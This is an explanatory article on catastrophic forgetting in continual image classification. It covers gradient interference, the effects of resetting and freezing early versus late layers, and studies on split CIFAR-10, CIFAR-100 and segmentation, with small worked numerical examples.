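# Catastrophic forgetting in sequential image classification and the roles of early and late layers

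## How a network loses an old image task while learning a new one

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's abrupt loss of accuracy on what it learned earlier when it trains on something new. In image classification, the network usually learns a sequence of tasks, each a period of training with its own data. For example, a network might first learn to tell airplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer apart, and then train on dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks without seeing the first five classes again. Afterwards, it misclassifies many more images of the first five classes than it did before the second task. Researchers in continual learning, the field that studies training in sequence, try to prevent this.

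Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, before modern image classifiers, using a small network that learned arithmetic. According to French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, the network trained on 17 sums that involved adding one until it got them all right, then trained on 17 that involved adding two. Within one to five learning trials on the new sums, correct answers on the old ones fell from 100 percent to 20 percent. Five trials later the figure was 1 percent, and by 15 trials it was zero. People who memorize a list of word pairs and then a conflicting list also forget the first one, but gradually. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in networks built to model human recognition memory. By French's account, all three researchers suspected that the networks forget because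 a single set of shared weights holds everything they have learned, which is also what makes them useful.

### Layers, backbone and head

An image network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a grid of numbers, combines them using its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on the result, called its activations. In a convolutional layer, the weights form small filters, typically 3 by 3 pixels, that slide across the input, and each filter produces one output channel. Early layers are near the input and late layers are near the output. Many papers call early layers "lower" and late layers "higher", "deeper" or "top". Experimenters often treat a block of consecutive layers as one unit, called a stage.

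Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, split the network into a backbone and a head and write its output as $g(f(x;\theta_B);\theta_h)$. The backbone $f$, with weights $\theta_B$, turns an image $x$ into a list of features. The head $g$, a single linear layer with weights $\theta_h$, turns the features into one score per class. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

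Early layers are usually thought to detect features that nearly every photograph contains, such as edges, while late layers detect features specific to the classes in the training set. *Same Methods, Different Rankings* (2026) calls this well established. Hess and colleagues explain that, if this is right, a later task can reuse the early layers almost unchanged but is likely to overwrite the late ones. This is still a prediction, because knowing what a layer detects isn't enough to know how far new training will change it or how much accuracy will be lost as a result.

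### Why the new task damages the old one

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the class scores are on the training images. At each step the optimizer computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change, and moves the weights a little the opposite way. During task 2, the loss is computed only on task 2 images. The optimizer is changing the weights that task 1 depends on, and nothing in the procedure prevents a step that ruins performance on task 1.

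Write $L_1$ for the loss on task 1, and $g_1$ and $g_2$ for the gradients of the two tasks' losses at the current weights $\theta$. One step of task 2 training with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights to $\theta - \eta g_2$. To first order, the task 1 loss changes by

$$L_1(\theta - \eta g_2) - L_1(\theta) \approx -\eta\, g_1 \cdot g_2 .$$

If the dot product of the two tasks' loss gradients is positive, a small training step on task 2 also improves task 1. If it is negative, the step makes task 1 worse. In *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018) call the first case transfer and the second interference, and define both for any pair of training examples.

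A toy network has three weights, the first in an early layer and the other two in late layers. The gradients of the task 1 and task 2 losses are $g_1 = (0.5,\ 2,\ -1)$ and $g_2 = (0.4,\ -1,\ 1)$, and the learning rate is $\eta = 0.1$. Multiplying the gradients weight by weight gives 0.2, −2 and −1, which add up to −2.8, so one gradient step on task 2 raises the task 1 loss by about 0.28. The early weight lowers the loss by about 0.02, and the two late weights raise it by about 0.20 and 0.10. Because a dot product is a sum over weights, one can always divide the damage from a single small step among the layers in this way. Over thousands of steps the shares no longer add up, because a change in an early layer alters the input of every layer after it.

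Riemer and colleagues tie both interference and transfer to weight sharing. Two examples that use entirely separate weights cannot interfere, but learning one cannot help with the other either, so keeping tasks separate also prevents useful transfer between them.

If training on task 1 ran until $L_1$ reached a minimum, then $g_1$ is zero at the start of task 2 and the first-order formula predicts no forgetting. Forgetting must then be estimated from the second-order term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H_1 \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the total change in the weights and $H_1$, the Hessian, measures how sharply $L_1$ curves in each direction. The amount of forgetting therefore depends heavily on the direction in which training on task 2 moves the weights. Moving 0.1 along a direction with curvature 50 adds 0.25 to $L_1$, while moving the same distance along a direction with curvature 0.1 adds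 0.0005.

Training on a new task changes the network's weights in directions that sharply increase the old task's loss. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, using CIFAR-100 images split into ten tasks, among other sequences. Nearly 10 percent of the new-task update lay along the 0.06 percent of directions in which the old-task loss curves most sharply. Random changes to the weights did almost no harm to the old task. A second-order estimate, which includes curvature, tracked the real rise in old-task loss, most closely at the start of new training. A first-order estimate, which uses only the slope, captured little of the rise and sometimes had the wrong sign.

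Similar data can't fully explain the effect, because the effect persisted when the old task was image classification and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences. Peng and colleagues attribute it to the weights that task 1 leaves behind. These weights are close to low-rank, meaning that a few directions dominate, and they concentrate both the new gradients and the old task's sensitive directions in the same small subspace. The proof covers deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions, so applying the explanation to real image classifiers is a plausible extrapolation.

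This matters for gradient projection, a popular family of remedies. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) uses the first-order formula to show that an update at right angles to the stored gradients of old tasks removes the first-order damage, leaving a remainder of order $\eta^2$. Peng and colleagues' measurements suggest that this remainder causes most of the damage.

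### Split CIFAR-10 and three networks

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2021), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, split it into the two five-class tasks described at the start, and repeated the work on three other splits to check that the results did not depend on that choice. In their multi-head network, both tasks share the backbone and each has its own head. The network uses the task 1 head for task 1 images, so it chooses among only five classes, and guessing would score 20 percent.

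The experiments used three kinds of network that also appear in later work. VGG is a plain stack of layers, here with five stages of two convolutional layers, each ending in a pooling step that halves the width and height of the grid. In ResNet, a shortcut adds each block's input to its output, so the block only has to learn a correction. The ResNet used here has one initial convolution followed by four stages of two blocks, with two convolutions per block. DenseNet feeds each layer the outputs of all earlier layers in the same stage. A pattern that appears in all three networks is unlikely to be caused by the wiring of any one of them.

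The ResNet and the DenseNet also use batch normalization, but the VGG does not. For each channel, batch normalization subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation over the current batch of images, then applies a learned scale and shift. At test time there may be no batch, so it uses running averages collected during training. After task 2, those averages reflect task 2 images. A layer can therefore process an old image differently even if its filters have not changed, which complicates experiments meant to hold a layer fixed.

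### Counting what is lost

The standard measure of forgetting is accuracy on a task right after training on it, minus accuracy on the same task after training on later ones. Ramasesh and colleagues trained networks on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. Accuracy on the first five classes fell from 77.14% to 59.24% for the ResNet, a loss of 17.9 percentage points. It fell from 79.70% to 58.77% for the VGG, a loss of 20.9 points, and from 86.90% to 47.54% for the DenseNet, a loss of 39.4. The DenseNet had the highest accuracy before the second task and the lowest after it, but these are single figures without error bars and a poor basis for ranking architectures.

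Hess and colleagues argue for a second measure, relative forgetting, which divides the loss by what training on the task had gained:

$$\text{relative forgetting} = \frac{a_{\text{learned}} - a_{\text{later}}}{a_{\text{learned}} - a_{\text{start}}}$$

Here $a_{\text{start}}$ is accuracy on the task just before the network trains on it, $a_{\text{learned}}$ is accuracy right after that training, and $a_{\text{later}}$ is accuracy after the network has trained on further tasks. If $a_{\text{start}}$ is 0.20, the accuracy expected from guessing, the ResNet gained 0.571 and then lost 0.179, or 31 percent of that gain. The DenseNet lost 59 percent of its gain.

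Both calculations use the network's own head, so they measure output forgetting, which some papers call shallow forgetting. A network can fail at the output while its features still separate the old classes. To check for this, researchers train a new linear classifier, a linear probe, on the frozen features. Any loss the probe cannot recover is feature forgetting, or deep forgetting. The suspicion that forgetting can be superficial is old. French reports that Hetherington and Seidenberg retrained networks that seemed to have lost everything and found that they often relearned the old material very quickly, though later work found cases where the loss was not so superficial.

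### Three settings

How much a network appears to forget also depends on how it is tested. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, distinguish three settings. In task-incremental learning, the network receives each image's task label at test time and can use that task's head. In domain-incremental learning, it doesn't receive the label or need it, because every task has the same classes and only the images change. In class-incremental learning, it must choose among the classes from all tasks without the label, so it must also infer the task. The last two settings normally use a single head for all tasks.

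Two common benchmarks for sequential image classification use CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with 500 training images each, grouped into 20 superclasses of five. Ramasesh and colleagues built a distribution-shift version in which the network predicts the superclass and the subclasses change between tasks. The "aquatic mammals" images show dolphins in task 1 and whales in task 2, and the "trees" images show maples and then willows. This is a fairly natural example of domain-incremental learning. The other version, split CIFAR-100, divides the 100 classes into ten tasks of ten.

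Van de Ven and colleagues ran split CIFAR-100 under all three settings. The table gives final accuracy in percent, averaged over the ten tasks, for a network with no protection against forgetting and for one trained on all the data together.

| Setting | Tasks in sequence | All tasks together |
|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | 61.4 | 78.8 |
| Domain-incremental | 18.4 | 46.9 |
| Class-incremental | 7.7 | 49.8 |

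The 7.7 is about what a network would score if it got 77 percent of the last task right and everything else wrong. With a single head, the class probabilities must sum to one, so training on each image of a new class lowers the scores of all the old classes, and no old images appear to raise them again. In the domain-incremental row, output 1 stands for one class in the first task and an unrelated class in the second, so the new labels contradict the old ones.

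All these losses arose in the late layers. Van de Ven and colleagues had pretrained the five convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 and kept them frozen, so only the two fully connected layers and the head learned the sequence. Late layers can evidently produce severe forgetting by themselves. The experiment did not test whether early layers would have added to the forgetting if they had also been trained on the sequence.

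Forgetting scores are hard to interpret without the experimental setting. Trivedi and Melwani (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, trained an 18-layer ResNet on the ten tasks of split CIFAR-100 and saw accuracy on the first task drop from 0.548 (0.630 in another of their tables) to 0.000. Guessing among ten classes would give 0.1, so the network was almost certainly choosing among all 100, although they do not state which kind of head they used. The gap between that zero and the 0.5924 from split CIFAR-10 would therefore reflect differences between the heads more than differences between the backbones.

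### Which layers are to blame

Researchers now usually attribute forgetting to the late layers. *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) states as background that layers close to the output contribute disproportionately to forgetting and that the final layer is biased toward new classes. The gradient account alone doesn't explain this, because Task 2 gradients reach every layer, and one could just as well expect a small disturbance in an early layer to grow as it passes through the network.

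Identifying which layers are responsible for forgetting requires experiments on particular layers, and each method defines "responsible" differently. A layer reset restores one layer's weights from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) made at the end of task 1, then measures how much task 1 accuracy returns. Layer freezing holds some layers fixed during task 2 to test whether the new task suffers, which shows whether those layers needed to change. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) scores from 0 to 1 how similar a layer's activations on the same images are before and after task 2. Linear probes test how well a linear classifier can still separate the classes using each layer's features.

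In the 2020 preprint of their paper, Ramasesh and colleagues mention a method, weight orthogonalization, under which late layers can change by any amount without the network forgetting, so a low similarity score does not prove that a layer's change caused forgetting. Resetting a layer to its earlier weights can also make that layer appear responsible for forgetting when its features are intact and only the layers after it have stopped matching them.

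## Putting old weights back, layer by layer

If training on task 2 damages task 1 performance mainly by changing the late layers, then restoring those layers to their task 1 weights should repair most of the damage, and restoring the early layers should repair little. Ramasesh and colleagues tested this on split CIFAR-10. They trained each network on task 1 and then task 2, reset a block of consecutive stages to their task 1 weights, and measured task 1 accuracy without retraining.

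In their 2020 preprint, Ramasesh and colleagues ran two series of tests. In one, they restored the last stage, then the last two, and so on towards the input. In the other, they started at the first stage and worked towards the output. They did not restore the head, specifying that the restored block starts just below it. Training on task 2 produces no gradient for the task 1 head, so task 1 images still pass through the head as it was after training on task 1.

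Here $A$ is the early stages and $B$ the late stages, with a subscript for the task they were last trained on. After task 2 the network computes $B_2(A_2(x))$ for an image $x$. Restoring the task 1 weights from the output end gives $B_1(A_2(x))$, and restoring them from the input end gives $B_2(A_1(x))$. Both are hybrids, combinations of weights that no training run produced.

In the VGG, the ResNet and the DenseNet, task 1 accuracy rose much more when the restored stages were at the output end. Ramasesh and colleagues published these results as curves without a table, so the ordering is clearer than the sizes. The curves lie between roughly 50 and 80 percent for the VGG, and between roughly 50 and 90 percent for the other two. After task 2, the early stages still produce features that the old late stages can use, but the new late stages work poorly with the old head even when they receive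 exactly the features that the early stages produced after task 1.

The stages differ greatly in size, though. The five VGG stages have 16, 32, 64, 128 and 128 channels, and the number of weights in a convolution grows with the product of its input and output channels. The last two stages therefore hold about 88 percent of the convolutional weights, and the first two hold under 3 percent, so restoring the last two undoes task 2 training in far more of the network than restoring the first two. The experiment locates the damage by depth, and a comparison per weight might show a smaller difference between early and late layers.

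### Retraining the late stages, or giving each task its own

A plain reset of the late stages can fail even if the early stages still produce features that are useful for task 1. The old late stages were trained on the features that the early stages produced at the end of task 1, and the early stages have changed since. If accuracy does not return, the features may be ruined or just different.

To separate these cases, Ramasesh and colleagues froze the first $N$ stages at their task 2 weights, reset the remaining stages to their task 1 weights, and retrained them on task 1. Retraining only the last couple of stages restored nearly all of the original accuracy. Some of the retrained networks exceeded the original accuracy, which suggests that training on task 2 had improved the features in the middle of the network.

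This experiment is more forgiving than the plain reset, perhaps too forgiving, because two retrained stages can learn a good deal from scratch. High accuracy therefore does not prove that the frozen stages preserved anything specific to task 1. A useful control would retrain the same late stages on top of early stages that were never trained on task 1. Ramasesh and colleagues ran a control of that kind for linear classifiers but describe none for the retrained stages. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), a robotics study, includes a similar comparison. The researchers swapped the backbone and the action head (the part that outputs movements) between checkpoints from successive tasks. They then retrained on an old task, starting from the backbone that had since learned a newer one, and compared the learning speed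 with the first time, when the backbone had not yet been trained on the old task. They concluded that these robot models keep relevant knowledge of earlier tasks even though their performance drops.

Ramasesh and colleagues also tried giving each task its own late stages while sharing the early ones, so that training on task 2 could not change task 1's late stages. Two task-specific stages recovered a significant fraction of the lost accuracy in all three architectures. If task 2's late stages start as copies of task 1's, this method is equivalent to the plain reset, because after training on task 2 the network again computes $B_1(A_2(x))$ for a task 1 image. The method works only when the task each image comes from is known, and the researchers offered it as evidence about late layers, not as a remedy. It also requires duplicating a large part of the network for every task, two stages out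 of four or five.

The last variant involves no reset. One copy of each network trained on task 1 alone for 270 epochs (passes through the training images). Another trained on task 1 for 90 epochs, on task 2 for 90, and on task 1 again for 90. The second copy's task 1 accuracy fell sharply during task 2, recovered quickly afterwards, and ended higher than that of the copy trained only on task 1. The effect was strongest in the ResNet, weaker in the VGG and DenseNet, and consistent across different splits of the ten classes.

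The most likely explanation is the amount of data. Each task has 25,000 training images, the researchers used no data augmentation, and these networks typically fit the whole training set within about 30 epochs. Another 180 epochs on the same images can add little, whereas training on task 2 doubles the number of images the early layers train on. Whatever the reason, some of the changes task 2 makes to the shared layers improve performance on task 1, and a measure that counts only the damage will miss them.

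Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, show a tentative sign of the same thing. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) tracked individual features in one as it trained on five two-class CIFAR-10 tasks in sequence, with four random seeds. The results hinted that early layers gain capacity as tasks accumulate, whereas Ramasesh and colleagues had described early layers as mostly stable. The paper describes the experiment as limited in scale and the discrepancy as worth investigating.

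### Where the reset came from

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) used resets to study networks trained on only one task in *Are All Layers Created Equal?* After training, they reset a single layer to its initial random values, left the other layers unchanged, and measured test error without retraining. They called the layer robust if the error barely changed and critical if it rose.

In a fully connected network with three hidden layers, trained to recognize handwritten digits, the first layer was critical and the others were robust. The late layers became more robust as the network grew wider, and were somewhat less robust on CIFAR-10 than on digits. VGG networks on CIFAR-10 had many sensitive layers, mostly near the input, while the late layers tolerated the reset. In ResNets the sensitive blocks were spread through the depth, mostly at the start of each stage, where the shortcut cannot pass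 its input through unchanged because the grid size changes. Resetting one of the other blocks of a 152-layer ResNet raised its CIFAR-10 error only from 8.54 to 8.74 percent on average.

In a VGG, the early layers seem critical and the late ones dispensable, yet the late layers account for most of the forgetting. Both findings can hold for the same network. Zhang and colleagues reset layers to their random starting values and tested the task the network had just learned, which shows whether a layer needed training at all. Ramasesh and colleagues restored layers to their weights from the end of task 1 and tested task 1 after the network had learned another task, which shows whether undoing the later changes to a layer recovers performance on task 1.

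A second test from 2019 helps to explain how a layer can need no training and still cause forgetting. Zhang and colleagues also replaced layers' weights with new random values drawn from the same distribution as the starting ones. In the digit network, replacing any layer this way reduced accuracy to chance. Restoring the late layers' own starting values was harmless, presumably because the first layer had adapted to them during training. Training on task 2 changes the late layers' weights, so it can cause forgetting even if training on task 1 added almost nothing useful to them.

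Zhang and colleagues also found that the effects of resetting layers are not additive. In a network with five hidden layers, resetting any one layer after the first did little harm, but resetting all of them together was very harmful. By choosing alternate layers, they could reset about half the network at once without much harm. If the effect of resetting a layer depends on which other layers are also reset, the two curves for split CIFAR-10 do not simply show each stage's share of the forgetting.

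### A network with two weights

The smallest network with an early and a late layer has one weight in each. Let its output be the product of the two weights, and let the correct output for task 1 be 2. Training on task 1 leaves the weights at (1, 2), early weight first, so the output is correct. Training on task 2 then changes them to (3, −1), and the output becomes −3. The table lists the four possible combinations of old and new weights.

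| Early weight | Late weight | Output | Error on task 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (task 1) | 2 (task 1) | 2 | 0 |
| 3 (task 2) | −1 (task 2) | −3 | 5 |
| 3 (task 2) | 2 (task 1) | 6 | 4 |
| 1 (task 1) | −1 (task 2) | −1 | 3 |

Restoring the late weight first cuts the error from 5 to 4, and restoring the early weight then removes the remaining 4, so the late weight accounts for a fifth of the damage. Restoring the early weight first cuts the error from 5 to 3, and restoring the late weight then removes the remaining 3, so the late weight accounts for three fifths. Neither weight has a fixed share of the damage, because the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other.

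A real network with four stages can be checked by restoring the last two stages and, separately, the first two. If each stage had a fixed share of the damage, the accuracy recovered in the two cases would add up to the whole loss. In the two-weight network, the corresponding sum is 1 + 2 = 3, but the total loss is 5. Restoring from the output and restoring from the input are only two of the many possible orders. A five-stage VGG has 32 combinations of old and new stages, and none of them needs any training, so testing them all would take little compute.

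Some theory avoids the problem by assumption. Moser, Anwar and colleagues (2026), in *Layers Matter*, start from the second-order estimate of forgetting, $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}H_1\Delta$, and assume that the Hessian has no entries linking weights in different layers. Forgetting then splits into a sum with one term per layer:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{\ell}\big(\Delta^{(\ell)}\big)^{\top} H_1^{(\ell)}\,\Delta^{(\ell)}$$

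They say openly that this is approximate in real architectures, where shortcuts and normalization create such links. The two-weight network shows how badly it can fail even for tiny changes. Take half the squared error as the loss. At (1, 2) the Hessian is

$$H_1=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and the 2s off the diagonal are the link between the layers. Now move the weights to (1.1, 1.8). The output is 1.98 and the loss is 0.0002. The layer-by-layer sum gives $\tfrac{1}{2}(4\times0.01+1\times0.04)=0.04$, which is 200 times too large, because the increase in the early weight and the decrease in the late one almost cancel.

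Resetting one weight can increase the error if the other has also changed, because the two no longer match. In the same example, starting from (1.1, 1.8), restoring only the late weight gives an output of 2.2, and restoring only the early weight gives 1.8. Either reset raises the error from 0.02 to 0.2. A stage that seems to gain nothing from a reset may have changed in step with its neighbours, so its low score is weak evidence that it played no part.

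Moser and colleagues also measured how sharply the loss curves as each layer's weights change, using networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. In a 50-layer ResNet, the highest curvature was 3,167 in the first residual stage and 23.5 in the head, so early layers are far more dangerous to change per unit of movement. By the upper bound they derive, the head would have to move nearly 12 times as far as that early stage to do equal damage. This is consistent with the resets, which measure the total effect of however far each layer moved. It suggests that late layers are blamed for forgetting because they move far, not because the old task is especially sensitive to them. The measurements come from pretrained networks, so they are only a rough guide to the small networks trained on split CIFAR-10.

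A successful reset shows that returning a block to its task 1 weights is enough to recover a given amount of accuracy when the other stages stay as task 2 left them. It doesn't show that the network stored task 1 in that block. In the two-weight network, the answer 2 depends on the product of the weights, and (1, 2), (2, 1) and (4, 0.5) are equally good solutions, so it makes little sense to ask which weight holds it. Retraining doesn't identify one either, because either layer can correct the whole error. With the early weight frozen at 3, training on task 1 brings the late weight to 2/3, and with the late weight frozen at −1, it brings the early weight to −2, with no error in either case.

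A reset also brings in outside information, because the old weights come from a saved file. Resetting every layer therefore guarantees recovery. Trivedi and Melwani evaluated saved checkpoints after later training and found exactly the original accuracy each time, as they would with any unaltered file, so the result doesn't show what the final network retains. They also changed the final weights without replacing them, by adding multiples of an old task's weight change to the network that had learned all ten tasks. Accuracy stayed near chance whether they used the correct task's change or another task's. Adding the old change leaves all the later changes in place, so it falls well short of a reset.

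The same problem of interpretation arises in language models. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare a base model with a version trained to follow instructions. They copy the weights of one small component at a time from the trained model into the base model, and measure how much of the difference in an internal signal for instruction-following this recovers. They prefer copying weights to copying activations because a component can look critical when it only collects or amplifies signals from earlier layers. By their account, some early components are candidate sources of the behaviour, while middle layers gather and route the signal and later layers turn it into output. A late stage in an image classifier could play the same role. Restoring it would then help because the early stages still supply the signal, as the good performance of $B_1(A_2(x))$ suggests.

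### Batch normalization and the missing head

Batch normalization affects how far the original result generalizes, because its running averages describe task 2 images by the time of the reset. Suppose a channel had mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on task 1 images, and its stored values are now 0.5 and 2. Normalization used to map an activation of 1 to 1 and now maps it to 0.25, even if every filter has been restored. Ramasesh and colleagues describe restoring parameters but do not mention the running averages, so it is unclear whether they restored those too. Their VGG has no batch normalization and shows the same pattern, so the averages cannot be the whole cause.

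Zhang and colleagues left batch normalization out of their main experiments. When they added it to a 16-layer VGG trained on CIFAR-10, none of the layers was still robust to having its old weights put back. In ResNets, the earlier pattern remained. A profile of important layers measured in one network may therefore not hold for the same architecture with a different normalization.

The head is the larger omission. In a multi-head network the old head never changes, so restoring the entire backbone must return the original accuracy, and all forgetting is attributed to the backbone by construction. That is a fair way to study the backbone, but it cannot detect damage to the head of a single-head network, where new classes compete with old ones in the same final layer. Trivedi and Melwani's ResNet had dropped to zero accuracy on its first task, and they recovered 75.7 percent of the original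 accuracy by training a new head and changing nothing else.

The new task's head can increase forgetting even in the multi-head case, because it starts from random weights and at first sends large, poorly informed gradients into the backbone. In the 2020 preprint, Ramasesh and colleagues trained only the new head for up to five epochs before training the rest of the network. All three architectures then forgot less of the old task, with a negligible effect on the new one. Some of the late-stage damage measured by resetting weights may therefore come from the untrained head.

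### The same hybrids in image segmentation

Kalb and Beyerer (2022), in *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation*, built these hybrids differently. They trained a segmentation network, which labels every pixel of an image, on 15 object classes and a background class from a standard photograph collection, and then on five more object classes. They ran an image through the early layers of the new network and fed the activations from layer $n$ into layer $n+1$ of the old network. An earlier method for comparing networks inserts a trained translation layer at the join, but they left it out because the two networks' activations were already very similar.

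The procedure passes activations between two networks, but the result is again $B_1(A_2(x))$, the network obtained by restoring everything after layer $n$, including the old classifier. Kalb and Beyerer interpret its performance as a measure of how far the activations at layer $n$ have drifted from those the old late layers were trained on. If the hybrid performs well, the early layers have not drifted in a way that hurts the old late layers' performance.

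They found very little drift in the first five layers with every training method, and much more in the late layers, especially in the decoder, which turns features back into a full-size label map. The pattern from split CIFAR-10 therefore carries over to a harder task with a single shared classifier. They could place the join after any layer, which let them narrow down where one failure occurred. In a network trained with a penalty on weight changes, the hybrid joined after layer 17 still recognized people and other old classes, but the one joined after layer 18 labelled the same pixels as background.

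The jump between layers 17 and 18 came from the labels. In the second task, the photographs still contained objects from the old classes, but the labels marked them as background. The network therefore learned to treat evidence of a person, for example, as evidence of background, and this change occurred at one point in the decoder. When Kalb and Beyerer changed the loss so that a background label could also stand for an old class, the jump disappeared. This is stronger evidence of where the forgetting occurs than the hybrid alone, because they predicted the cause and removing it eliminated the effect.

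In another version of the second task, the images contained no old objects. The middle encoder layers (8 to 15) of the network trained without protection against forgetting drifted much more in this version. Even with the wrong label, the old objects had apparently helped keep those layers stable. Where forgetting happens therefore depends partly on what the new images contain, so the pattern from one pair of tasks may not hold for another.

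Kalb and Beyerer also tried retraining, with less success than in the split CIFAR-10 experiment. They froze the encoder of the unprotected network and retrained the decoder on all the classes. This raised its score from 9.0 to 27.9 out of 100, where the score measures how well predicted regions overlap the true ones. A network trained on all the classes together scored 54.6 after its decoder was retrained in the same way. Part of the difference from the CIFAR-10 result is that Kalb and Beyerer tested all the classes at once, whereas the CIFAR-10 experiment tested only the old five. The retrained networks still confused old classes with similar new ones, such as buses with trains, because the encoder had never been trained to tell them apart and late layers, whether retrained or not, cannot use a distinction that the early layers do not make.

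### Putting new layers into the old network

One can also run the experiment in reverse, starting from the undamaged network and inserting the changed layers one group at a time. Wu and Huang (2026) did this in *Lifecycle-Aware Federated Continual Learning in Mobile Autonomous Systems* with a network that labels Martian terrain. They simulated a fleet of 30 rovers, in which each rover trains on its own images and a server averages the resulting weights. The network first learned five terrain types, scoring 45.0 on the same kind of overlap measure, and later learned new ones while replaying some stored examples.

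When Wu and Huang put the new head into the old network, the score on the original terrain fell from 45.0 to 21.4. Inserting the new early layers lowered it by 1.4 points. Inserting the new late backbone layers raised it slightly, to 46.5, which suggests that the later training had improved those layers for the old task. They attribute 87.1 percent of the total change to the head. The scores they quote give a figure nearer 89 percent, but the head accounts for most of the change either way.

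Combining the old backbone with the new head is the same as restoring the new network's whole backbone to its old weights. In this single-head network, that would still leave the score at less than half its original value, whereas in the split CIFAR-10 networks it reverses all the forgetting. The two studies don't conflict, because the multi-head design protects the classifier head, the layer that caused most of the forgetting on Mars. But "late layers cause forgetting" can refer to either the last stages of the backbone or the classifier, and on Mars the last stages of the backbone were, if anything, helpful.

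The percentages can mislead because Wu and Huang changed one group at a time and divided each effect by the sum of the sizes of all three. The shares therefore add up to about 100 whether or not the layers interact. In the two-weight network, inserting the new early weight alone causes an error of 4, and inserting the new late weight alone causes an error of 3. Their method would assign shares of 57 and 43 percent, even though the two errors add up to 7 and the true damage is 5. Part of the harm from the new head could likewise come from pairing it with the old backbone, because it was trained on the new backbone's features.

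### Undoing part of a layer's change

Restoring a whole layer undoes every change in it, harmful or not. Kallel, Jamoussi and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting*, undo a chosen part of the change inside each hidden layer instead. They write a layer's weight matrix as a sum of modes,

$$W=\sum_k \sigma_k\,u_k v_k^{\top},$$

where each mode responds to one direction in the layer's input, $v_k$, and produces one direction in its output, $u_k$, with strength $\sigma_k$. In a large random matrix the strengths fall within a band that a theorem predicts. Training pushes some of them out of the band, and the researchers call the modes outside it the spectral edge and the rest the bulk.

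Let $\Delta W$ be the change that a new task made to the layer, and let $P_U$ and $P_V$ project onto the edge's output and input directions. The part of the change that involves the edge is

$$\Delta W-(I-P_U)\,\Delta W\,(I-P_V).$$

The subtracted term is the part that neither reads from the edge directions nor writes to them. Kallel and colleagues removed the edge part from every hidden layer of the trained network and measured the loss on all the tasks so far. As a control, they removed the part involving an equal number of randomly chosen bulk modes.

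The experiments covered an 18-layer ResNet trained on four 25-class portions of CIFAR-100, a robot controller and a small language model, each with five random seeds. The ResNet had a separate head for each task. From the second task on, its input layer, normalization scales and biases stayed fixed, so forgetting could come only from the weight matrices under study and the batch statistics. Removing the edge part of a later task's change lowered the loss on earlier tasks in 16 of 18 comparisons, and removing the bulk part helped far less.

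An edge removal might help more because it undoes a bigger change, just as restoring the last two VGG stages undoes the training of most of the network. Kallel and colleagues controlled for this, as the stage resets did not, by rescaling the two removals to the same size. The edge removal still generally left the earlier tasks with the lower loss. Because they altered all the hidden layers at once, the result does not rank early layers against late ones. It suggests that much of the harm within a layer comes from changes along a limited set of directions, which a whole-layer reset cannot separate from the rest.

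They also found that removing the edge part hurt performance on the task just learned more than the bulk control did, after every task and in all three networks. Ramasesh and colleagues plotted only task 1 accuracy after their resets, but returning the late stages to their task 1 weights presumably erased much of what the network had learned on task 2. Using separate late stages for each task avoids this tradeoff, as long as there is a way to identify which task an image belongs to.

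## Freezing layers while the new task is learned

Ramasesh and colleagues also froze layers during task 2 instead of restoring them afterwards. They trained each network on task 1, froze its first $N$ stages, trained the remaining stages and a new head on task 2, and recorded task 2 accuracy. They varied $N$ from zero, which is ordinary training, to every stage, which leaves only the head to train.

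Freezing the earliest stages reduced task 2 accuracy very little, across architectures and on both split CIFAR-10 and the distribution-shift version of CIFAR-100. The researchers plot the results as curves and don't name the stage at which accuracy begins to drop in each network. On split CIFAR-10, the curves lie between roughly 60 and 80 percent for the VGG and between 70 and 90 for the ResNet. On the distribution-shift tasks, they lie between roughly 75 and 90 percent for the ResNet and between 80 and 95 for the DenseNet. Even fully freezing the backbone therefore lowered task 2 accuracy by about 20 points at most and left it far above chance.

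The VGG's early stages also hold few of its weights, so the low cost is less surprising than it sounds.

### What a cheap freeze shows

The experiment shows that a network can learn task 2 well on top of early layers frozen after task 1. The 2020 preprint by Ramasesh and colleagues also concluded from it that the earliest layers are "not forgetting (changing)" during sequential training. That doesn't follow, because the experiment froze those layers and so can't show whether they change when they are free to. The 2021 version more carefully treats the result as a sign that task 2 might reuse early features, then uses CKA to check whether this happens in ordinary training.

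The experiment also does not show that changes in the late layers caused the forgetting, because it measured accuracy on task 2, not on task 1. In the two-weight network, whose output is the product of an early and a late weight, training on task 1 leaves the weights at (1, 2), and task 2 requires an output of −3. If the early weight is frozen at 1, training moves the late weight to −3. If the late weight is frozen at 2, training moves the early weight to −1.5. Either way, the network learns task 2 perfectly and its error on task 1 is 5.

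Ramasesh and colleagues always froze layers starting from the input end, so a comparison with freezing the late stages and training the early ones is missing. Recording task 1 accuracy in those runs would also show how much forgetting remains when only some stages can change.

### The weights that kept training

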